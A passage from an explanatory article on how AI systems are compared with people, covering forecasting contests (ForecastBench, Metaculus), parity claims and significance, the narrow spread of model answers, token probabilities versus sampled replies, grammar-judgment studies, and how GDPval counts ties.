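depending on whether the event happens. These are the Brier scores. So accuracy judges a forecast at one cut-off, and the Brier score averages over all of them equally. The logarithmic score averages over them too, but gives more weight to cut-offs near 0 and 1.

Because of that difference in weighting, two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose nine of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives each event a probability of 0.999 has a Brier score of 0.100 and a logarithmic score of −0.69, while one who gives each 0.75 has scores of 0.113 and −0.40. The first does better on the Brier score but much worse on the logarithmic score, which penalizes a near-certain miss much more heavily. The two best-known contests between people and AI use different scores, so a model could in principle lead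 in one and trail in the other with the same forecasts.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests probability forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Each fortnightly round has 500 yes-or-no questions, split into two equally weighted halves. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from databases, such as whether Summer McIntosh will still hold a swimming record in a month's time. The rest are "market questions" from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

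ForecastBench's human benchmark is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that 39 of them answered one round of questions in July 2024. Newer models answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score, so a score of zero means the forecast was as accurate as the market price.

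In October 2025, superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, compared both scores with 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. The superforecasters had removed 68% of that error and GPT-4.5 had removed 60%. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year and were projected to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

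In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time.

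Whether AI or the superforecasters ranked higher depended on the questions. Cassi's system was the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list of dataset questions. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that the superforecasters were still in the top row of the table the Institute posted with its announcement.

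Comparing published scores from different dates can also be misleading. In March 2026 the Institute began to report a Brier Index, $100(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}})$, which is 50 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that this conversion leaves the rankings unchanged. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reported in April that the superforecasters led AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6, even though their forecasts were the same ones from 2024.

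Dominus traces the drop to the index, which adds back the average difficulty of the whole question pool, and the pool had become harder. On the adjusted Brier score, the superforecasters were 0.017 better than the market price on both dates, so the change in the lead came entirely from the AI side. The index figures imply that the leading AI entry went from about 0.002 worse than the market price to 0.022 better.

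### Market prices in the question

ForecastBench's market questions include the market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the July announcement didn't examine whether the newer systems forecast independently or also mostly copy the market price.

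Copying market prices can't by itself explain a lead over the superforecasters, because they saw the prices too. Dominus found a price attached to all 90 of their market questions, and some of their written reasons refer to it. Dominus also calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the displayed price would have scored 70.9 on the August index. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than that, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher.

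Most systems did no better than the copier. The Institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the market prices, barely above the score for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with them. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the entries because it uses the market price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price in the question. Some of the 442 may simply have copied the older price.

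Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because others had singled them out beforehand. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters than for Cassi, which the Institute had named because it ranked first on largely the same data.

Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was for a time below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so all three would get full marks for accuracy. Their Brier scores would also barely differ, at 0 for the superforecasters, about 0.006 for a forecast of 92%, and 0.012 for one of 89%. If the Fed had not cut rates,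 the superforecasters' logarithmic score would have been minus infinity. It would take many such meetings to show whether their certainty reflects skill.

### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment mainly objects that the human scores come from one exercise two years ago, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss each question and revise their answers as news arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time.

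The difficulty adjustment partly addresses this problem. In the Institute's simulations, the ranking by adjusted Brier score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had faced an unusually easy or hard mix of market questions, and found that correcting for the mix would improve their score by only 0.0006. But neither check measures how well superforecasters would do today, or in teams. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, though Good Judgment expects the same problem to return if the design stays the same.

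### One model against a crowd

Another objection is that the comparison was unfair to the models. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that they set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. For the average of $n$ forecasts, the advantage is exact:

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

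The Brier score of an average forecast is better than the forecasters' average Brier score by the variance of their forecasts. If three people give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.117, but their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. Taking the median usually helps in a similar way, though no exact formula like this applies. The difference of 0.027 in this example is larger than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, so that gap could have come from combining the superforecasters' forecasts as much as from their individual skill.

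This objection was much weaker by July 2026, at least for the leading entry, Cassi's system. That system combines forecasts from several models, so the comparison was then between a group of people and a group of models.

### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best bots on the same new questions. Each bot is a program that uses one or more language models to research and forecast. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

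Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score,

$$100 \ln\frac{p_\text{bots}}{p_\text{Pros}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability a team gave to what happened. This is the difference between the two logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. If the bots say 0.60 and the Pros say 0.75, the bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, since $e^{-0.20} = 0.82$.

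The table combines the season scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) with the intervals from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). The summer interval is an estimate from the published p-value.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
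| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | No (p = 0.935) |

Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every Metaculus contest by a large margin. That fairly described the results up to mid-2025, but the two contests since then have been close.

The spring contest shows how the choice of score can change the result. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions. Counting only wins gives the humans a clear lead, because a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win. But many of the bots' wins were larger, so the average head-to-head gap was small and shows no clear leader. Counting wins shows which side is usually closer to the truth, but someone who acts on the probabilities needs the average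 because it also reflects how much closer.

The result also varied by question type. In spring the bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numeric questions. Some types had few questions, so these differences may be noise. In the second quarter of 2025 the Pros led by at least 14 points on all three types, so the choice of type would not have changed who led.

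The make-up of the bot team mattered more. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for a team of the ten best. Picking the best bots after seeing their results would favour the lucky ones, so Metaculus chooses them using questions that the Pros don't answer. The contest therefore shows that good bots come close to good human forecasters when combined, but not that the typical bot does.

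People do better against AI in individual rankings than in team scores. In summer the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. This suggests that facing a crowd is not the only reason single models lose. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because in the spring contest, at least, the Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so an individual Pro's forecast already drew on the group.

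### Choosing which questions to forecast

Metaculus ranks individuals by their total score, which penalises a strong bot for skipping questions. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut forecast 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th. Its average score per question would have put it fifth, above six of the ten Pros. But that average had a wide uncertainty range, from 11 to 35 points, and a bot that skips hard questions could look better than it is. ForecastBench limits this problem by requiring entrants to forecast at least 95% of the questions and filling in any missing forecasts with 0.5.

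The choice of questions can change whether an AI system or the human crowd scores better. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that searched for news and combined several model forecasts. Over all the test questions, the crowd did better, with a Brier score of 0.149 to the system's 0.179. When the system forecast only where the crowd's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, it did slightly better than the crowd, scoring 0.238 to the crowd's 0.240.

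Both the system's and the crowd's scores got worse, because those questions were harder to call. The crowd's worsened more because the rule had removed the questions on which it was confident and usually right, and the system was no more skilled than before. Dominus found a similar pattern in ForecastBench, where the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%. Selecting questions this way, unlike selecting them by a system's own confidence, requires already having the crowd's answer. It could help someone decide when a second opinion is worth having, but it can't support a claim that the system matches the crowd in general.

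### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

When a significance test is inconclusive, the data are compatible with equal skill, but they may also be compatible with a sizeable lead for either side. The 8.9-point gap in the fourth quarter of 2024 was also not significant, and it would have been a mistake to call that parity.

A higher p-value isn't necessarily stronger evidence of equality. The summer 2026 gap was smaller than the spring one, but its p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, compared with 3.6 in spring. The summer result is therefore consistent with a larger lead for either humans or bots than the spring result was.

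Writers have variously reported these inconclusive results as a human win, a tie and an AI win. Wilson's headlines for both 2026 contests say that Pros beat bots, although Wilson explains in the text that neither lead was significant. In July, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called the contest between people and AI a "statistical dead heat" after people took the first two places and a bot took third in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest of about fifty questions. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", citing ForecastBench and the Cup.

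In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. But de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares results like these to exhibition matches and doesn't conclude from them that bots are as good as people. He also says that parity on ForecastBench means "statistically indistinguishable". The Forecasting Research Institute says that its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

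The more often AI systems are tested, the more likely one is to beat human forecasters by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one survey respondent's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If twenty systems were all as good as the superforecasters, at least one would probably rank above them. A headline about the first system to pass the human score would then be true but provide little evidence of skill.

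To show that two sides are equal, an analyst has to decide in advance the largest gap that would count as equal, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 5 points either way, the spring contest would just pass and the summer one would fail. With a limit of 2 points, both would fail. If the scores varied as much from question to question as they did in spring, narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 1,300 questions instead of 99.

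## Is the missing middle caused by the scoring or by the model?

In many comparisons, people give middle answers such as "unsure" and models never seem to. An analyst can check the model's response distribution to see why. If the model puts 0.40 on "yes" and 0.35 on "unsure", the scoring is the cause, because argmax keeps only "yes" and discards an answer that was almost as likely. If the model puts 0.98 on "yes", it would almost never answer "unsure" however it was scored, and it differs from people who hesitate over the same question.

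An average rating can fall in the middle even if nobody gave a middle rating. For example, fifteen ratings of 5 out of 100 and fifteen of 95 average 50.

The test result may also depend on whether the analyst uses the model's token probabilities, its repeated answers or its own description of the distribution.

### Ratings on a scale from 0 to 100

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, gave people and models a scale with many intermediate values. For each of the 210 items in their dataset, ProbCOPA, respondents rated how likely one event was to result from another, such as how likely a drought was to make crops perish or to contaminate the water. The items came from an older test in which respondents had to pick the more plausible of two effects, but in ProbCOPA each effect was rated separately.

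The researchers recruited 328 people and collected 25 to 30 ratings per item, each from a different person. Eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, then rated every item 30 times using the same guide to the scale. The models included Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

People's ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. The models rarely gave middle ratings, although GPT-5 did so more often than the others. Median ratings from models and people were similar when people found an effect very likely or very unlikely, but not when people's judgments fell between those extremes.

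The human middle ratings were reproducible. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, and their medians were similar across the whole scale. People did not closely agree on a medium rating for any item, but the middle medians don't seem to come from two opposed groups either. A statistical test found no evidence of more than one peak in any item's ratings, though with at most 30 ratings per item, it could have missed a small second group.

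The models' ratings also varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person. Kamath and colleagues measured this with differential entropy,

$$h = -\int f(x)\,\ln f(x)\,dx$$

where $f$ is the density of the ratings. Ratings spread evenly over 40 points have an entropy of $\ln 40 = 3.7$, and ratings spread evenly over 4 points have 1.4. Gemini 3 had lower entropy than people on all 210 items. Raising the temperature often made models produce endless random text before they reached human levels of variety, and asking them to adopt personas helped little. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought them closer to the human distribution, but not as close as the new group of people.

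This lack of spread is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than the missing middle ratings. Thirty runs of one model are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people, and nobody in the study rated the same item repeatedly. But a single person can easily rate an event at 50, so comparing one model with many people can't explain why the models rarely did.

The older test probably appears in the models' training data, so a model might have learned which effect is "right" and rated it too high. Written ratings may also differ from a model's internal probabilities, which most leading reasoning models don't expose. Still, no argmax rule, cut-off or forced choice removed the middle here, so the models' own answers are the more likely cause.

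### What models mean by "possible"

A misunderstanding of the scale probably doesn't explain why the models avoided the middle. In another experiment, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. Both studies tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models gave "even chance" a value close to 50 with almost no variation, and they ranked the expressions in the same order as people do.

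The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% in a benchmark that combines 20 human studies. The human average is misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

Analysts who convert hedges into numbers therefore need to know whose meaning they are using. Models gave higher values than people to both "likely" and "unlikely". The average values for the two words add up to 85 for people and about 96 for models. Someone who reads a model's "unlikely" in the usual human sense will tend to underestimate the probability the model assigns to the word.

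Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use these words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always answers 50 has an average error of 25 points. A model that divides the scale equally among $k$ words, and translates each word back to the midpoint of its range, has an average error of $25/k$ points, or 5 points with five words.

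The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, so their hedges carry usable information about probability. Mistral 7B's error was 27.0, worse than always answering 50, so converting its hedges into numbers would be misleading.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model may be able to describe a spread of answers that it doesn't produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o had to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

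Over five tasks of this kind, the distance between the requested distribution and the sampled answers, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged 0.52. Seven other versions of the instruction, including one that walked the model through a sampling procedure, brought the distance no lower than 0.43. When the model described the distribution instead, the distance fell to 0.03.

Changing the temperature could not fix this. A temperature of $T$ divides the difference between two log probabilities by $T$. On some tasks the difference between GPT-4o's top two answers was above 14, so the first was more than a million times as likely as the second. To turn a difference of 14 into a 70/30 split, the temperature would have to satisfy

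$$\frac{14}{T} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

which gives about 17. The highest setting available was 2. Argmax therefore hid very little in these cases, because the token probabilities already favoured one answer almost completely.

The same thing happened with survey questions when GPT-4o answered as a persona, a short demographic description of a respondent. The researchers ran each of 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times. The entropy of the answers averaged 9% of the maximum for five options, about the same as giving one answer 97% of the time and another 3%. For 57 of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same.

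On a larger set of 100 questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas were at a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, while a single description of the population's answers was closer, at 0.22. The description is the better choice for studying what the model has learned about a population, and the samples for studying what users will see.

### Why repeated samples are not a crowd

100 people can split 70/30 on a question even if each of them would give the same answer every time. A model that always gives the same answer is behaving like one of those people, so it is a mistake to count 100 calls to it as answers from 100 people.

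Personas don't remove this problem. A description based on age, sex, race, education, income and party fits many people, who may disagree with one another. A model that gives one answer for all of them leaves out that disagreement, even if its answer is plausible for an individual.

A fairer comparison would use one answer from each of many models. Parikh (2026) comes close in *The One-Word Census* by asking 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, eight times per category. For 20 of these categories, a set of human norms records the first example each person thought of. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's.

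Counting only each model's most frequent answer gives a similar result. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer got 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the people's. The models' votes were about as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. Different models therefore tend to choose the same answer, so the lack of variety does not come only from asking the same model repeatedly.

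Asking for a single word doesn't explain the concentration either, at least where one answer dominates. When Parikh dropped the length limit, "oak" was still the first answer in 95% of replies. The limit mattered more for names, where removing it changed the most common painter from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

The comparison with people is only approximate, because people listed as many examples as they could while models gave one, and the people were US undergraduates from around 2004. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap between people and models. But the models were more varied when naming a country. Sixty-six percent of the people named the United States, which appeared only twice in 820 model answers.

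For some models, the scoring rule did hide variety. Parikh repeated the test at temperature 0 and measured how unusual each model's answers were, on a scale where each additional bit means the answers are half as likely among the other models. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, going from one of the most unusual models to the least unusual. An analyst who saw only its temperature-0 answers would miss most of the variety in its samples. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, named gouda as its cheese in all eight original runs, so its unusual answers don't depend on random sampling.

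### What post-training does to variety

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, and later stages train the model towards replies that people prefer or that earn a reward. Two studies followed OLMo models, whose developers publish a copy after each stage. The distances in the table come from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, and the other columns come from Parikh.

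| Stage | OLMo 2: distance from the requested distribution | OLMo 3.1 32B: share matching other models' top answer | OLMo 3.1 32B: entropy of answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 | 23% | 3.19 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 | 54% | 1.35 |
| After preference training | 0.41 | 58% | 1.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 57% | 1.09 |

In the one-word test, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. Part of that change came from the model learning to answer questions at all, because a base model may simply continue the text. To limit this effect, Parikh compared the probabilities of about six common answers in each category. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning left that figure unchanged. But the average share of probability on that answer rose from 0.44 to 0.58. For this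 model, argmax would have shown a similar preference before and after fine-tuning, even though the model's samples became less varied.

More training doesn't always reduce variety. The base version of Qwen2.5 had an average distance of 0.20 from the requested distributions, compared with 0.17 for a version with much more training on other text and 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions. In a third family, Tülu 3, the later stages of post-training made answers slightly more varied. But base models are not reliable samplers either, since all three that the researchers tested failed on the two harder tasks.

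Longer texts show a related loss. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the openings of published short stories and compared each model's next sentence with the story writer's. The same model scored both sentences for surprise, measured as average negative log probability. The story writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising, and post-training widened the gap.

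That ratio partly reflects how Sui measured surprise. If a model has distribution $P$ and human writing has distribution $Q$, the model's expected surprise is $H(P)$ for its own text and $H(Q) + D(Q\,\|\,P)$ for human text. The second can be larger even if both kinds of writing are equally varied, because the model predicts its own style best. Sui therefore relies mainly on a measure that subtracts how predictable each sentence is without the preceding story. That measure also shows a gap, so models scoring their own writing probably doesn't fully explain the lower uncertainty.

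### When token probabilities and written answers disagree

A common way to read a model's distribution is to take the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. This can fail if the model would normally start with something else. Suppose "A" has probability 0.02, "B" has 0.01, and nearly all the rest is on "The", as in "The answer is...". Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to 100% gives 67% for A and 33% for B, but these figures are based on only 3% of the model's probability. The model could still choose B every time it answers in a full sentence.

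Reasoning creates another difference. If $r$ is the text a model writes before its answer $a$ to question $x$, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning favours A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, and the model then assigns 99% probability to the favoured option each time. The probability of the final answer token would suggest near-certainty in any single run, but across many runs the answers would split about 60/40. The first-token probability, measured before any reasoning, might match neither figure.

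Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, compared token probabilities with repeated samples on questions about whether one statement follows from another. About 100 people had answered each question. Measured with token probabilities, GPT-3's text-davinci-003 and Stable Vicuna were about equally far from the human distribution of answers, at 0.345 and 0.379. Measured with repeated samples, GPT-3 was much closer than Stable Vicuna, at 0.349 and 0.568. These models are old, but analysts still have to choose between the two methods.

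When a service hides token probabilities, repeated written answers are the most direct evidence of what users will see, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If a model gives an answer 35% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points with 30 samples and 9 with 100. An answer that never appears in 30 independent samples could still have a probability of nearly 10%.

Analysts also need to check that the sampling settings work. Of the 105 model services in Parikh's test, 47 appeared to ignore a request for temperature 0, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Varying the wording and the order of the options can reveal answers that one fixed prompt misses. But a model that changes its answer when the options are reordered may be reacting to their position rather than being unsure.

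### The dispute over grammar

The choice between written answers and probabilities was central to a dispute about whether models judge grammar as people do. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. Half were, and each model judged every sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time, said yes to 75% of the sentences, and often changed their answers. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models' judgements contrasted starkly with those of 80 people.

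A tendency to say yes can hide skill, as with the doctors who used different cut-offs. Text-davinci-003 was right 55.6% of the time and said yes 89.1% of the time, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the correct sentences and 84% of the incorrect ones. In the simple signal detection model, these rates give $d' = 0.64$. A neutral cut-off would have raised its accuracy only to about 63%, so the bias explains little of its poor result.

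*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) instead used the sentence probabilities of the two GPT-3 models. It paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature under test and checked whether the models gave the correct version a higher probability. They nearly always did, except for sentences with several nested clauses, on which people also did worse than chance.

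These probabilities also showed a middle ground that the verdicts had hidden. The more a model favoured a sentence over its partner, the more people accepted that sentence, with correlations of about 0.7. People were divided on some sentences. For example, 43% accepted adverb orders like the one in "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had counted as ungrammatical.

The original study also let models reply freely, while people had to press one of two keys. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave models the same two options, the bias towards yes disappeared for all but the older GPT-3 model. Both GPT-3 models still performed near chance, but the written verdicts of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 looked much more competent than their free replies had, and scored higher than people's by the original answer key.

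Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that this comparison held people and models to different standards, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the probability test compared two. If probability reveals grammatical knowledge, they argued, a single cut-off should separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. The best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other, although the same probabilities had given near-perfect results when sentences were compared in pairs.

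*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains how both results can be true. A sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and how common its message is. Suppose a message about one moon has a probability of $10^{-6}$, a message about several moons has a probability of $10^{-10}$, and a grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less likely.

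| Message | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One moon | "The moon emerges": $10^{-6}$ | "The moon emerge": $10^{-9}$ |
| Several moons | "The moons emerge": $10^{-10}$ | "The moons emerges": $10^{-13}$ |

The correct sentence is more likely in each row, but no cut-off separates the two columns, because "The moons emerge" is less likely than "The moon emerge". The older model GPT-2 ranks those two sentences the same way. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese also supported the theory's predictions, including the poor separation between correct and incorrect sentences when they aren't compared in pairs.

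The failed cut-off is therefore weak evidence that models lack grammatical knowledge. But success on sentence pairs doesn't show that a model can judge a sentence on its own, as people can. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's internal activity may represent grammaticality separately from sentence probability. If so, neither the model's probabilities nor its written judgments fully capture what it has learned.

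Later work also shows that probabilities are not always the better measure. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models on sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?" better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does. Sentence probabilities did better than written choices for the smaller models, but a forced choice between the two sentences did much better for the larger Gemma 4 models.

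Pasternak suggests that models rarely add emphasis without a reason, so both sentences are improbable and their probabilities are a noisy guide. In forced choice, the question includes both sentences, so the model only has to compare them. Replacing the capitals with random symbols, which models are even less likely to produce, reduced accuracy more for probabilities than for forced choice.

Forced choice also generally worked better than asking for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence, provided the order of the options didn't decide the answer. Pasternak presented every pair in both orders and combined the results. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) takes the same precaution, because otherwise the score of a model that always picks the first option would depend on where the correct sentence was placed.

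## What happens when ties and disagreements are turned into one winner?

Most professional work has no answer key, so evaluators ask graders which of two pieces of work is better. A grader may prefer either one or call a tie, and graders may disagree. An analyst who wants a single winner has to decide how to count the ties and disagreements.

OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, compares AI models with people in this way. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work that experienced professionals had done in their jobs. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people. Some graders may still have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks and three experts graded each attempt, which gives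 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best-performing model in the first results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The professionals won outright in the other 52.4%, so Claude would have been behind even if every tie had counted as a win for it.

### What a tie is worth

Suppose graders prefer the model's work in 30% of comparisons, call a tie in 25%, and prefer the human's work in 45%. An analyst could report any of these scores:

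| Rule | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 55% | 70% |
| Clear wins only | 30% | 45% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Ties dropped | 40% | 60% |

The human is ahead in every row. But someone who read only that the model "wins or ties" 55% of the time could easily think the model was ahead, because a share above 50% usually means a lead. Here the human's and the model's shares add up to 125% because each tie counts for both sides.

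Let $W$, $T$ and $L$ be the model's shares of wins, ties and losses. With half credit for ties, its score is

$$W + \frac{T}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{W - L}{2}$$

and with ties dropped it is

$$\frac{W}{W + L} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{W - L}{2(1 - T)}$$

Whether ties are dropped or counted as half a win, the score is above one half exactly when the model wins more often than it loses. Dropping ties only makes the lead look larger. Let $W$, $T$ and $L$ be the shares of wins, ties and losses. The wins-or-ties score, $X = W + T$, passes one half whenever $W + T > L$, which can happen even when the model loses more often than it wins. If a developer publishes only $X$, the model has more wins than losses only if $T < 2X - 1$. For a score of 55%, this means ties must make up less than 10% of comparisons.

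The choice of rule can also change which of two models ranks higher. A second model with 42% wins, 58% losses and no ties would score 42% under either rule. That is below the first model's 42.5% when ties get half credit, but above its 40% when ties are dropped.

Counting ties as successes makes sense for a manager who would happily accept work as good as a professional's at a lower price. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time such a manager could save by trying a model first and redoing the work if it falls short. If the model takes $M$ minutes, checking takes $R$, a professional takes $H$, and the model's work is good enough with probability $w$, the expected time is

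$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

With $R = 109$, $H = 404$ and GPT-5's $w$ of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes instead of 404. Patwardhan and colleagues call $w$ the "win rate", but 39% is close to the combined share of wins and ties that OpenAI later published for GPT-5. If $w$ counted only clear wins, the expected time would be about 374 minutes.

### Three ways to score the same models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports the share of clear wins and the share of wins or ties for three models, so readers can calculate the shares of ties and losses by subtraction. It also includes a row labelled "no ties" but doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated it.

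| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Half credit for ties | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Ties dropped | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| OpenAI's "no ties" score | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The choice of rule doesn't change who is ahead. GPT-5 lost more often than it won, and both versions of GPT-5.2 won more often than they lost. But the professionals won or tied in 50.2% of their comparisons with GPT-5.2 Thinking, so each side matched or beat the other more than half the time.

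How ties are counted changes how fast the models seem to be improving. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the gain is 32 points on wins or ties, 24 on the "no ties" score, and 14 on clear wins. It also changes the Pro version's lead over Thinking, which is only 3 points on wins or ties but 10 on clear wins, because many of Pro's additional wins replaced ties.

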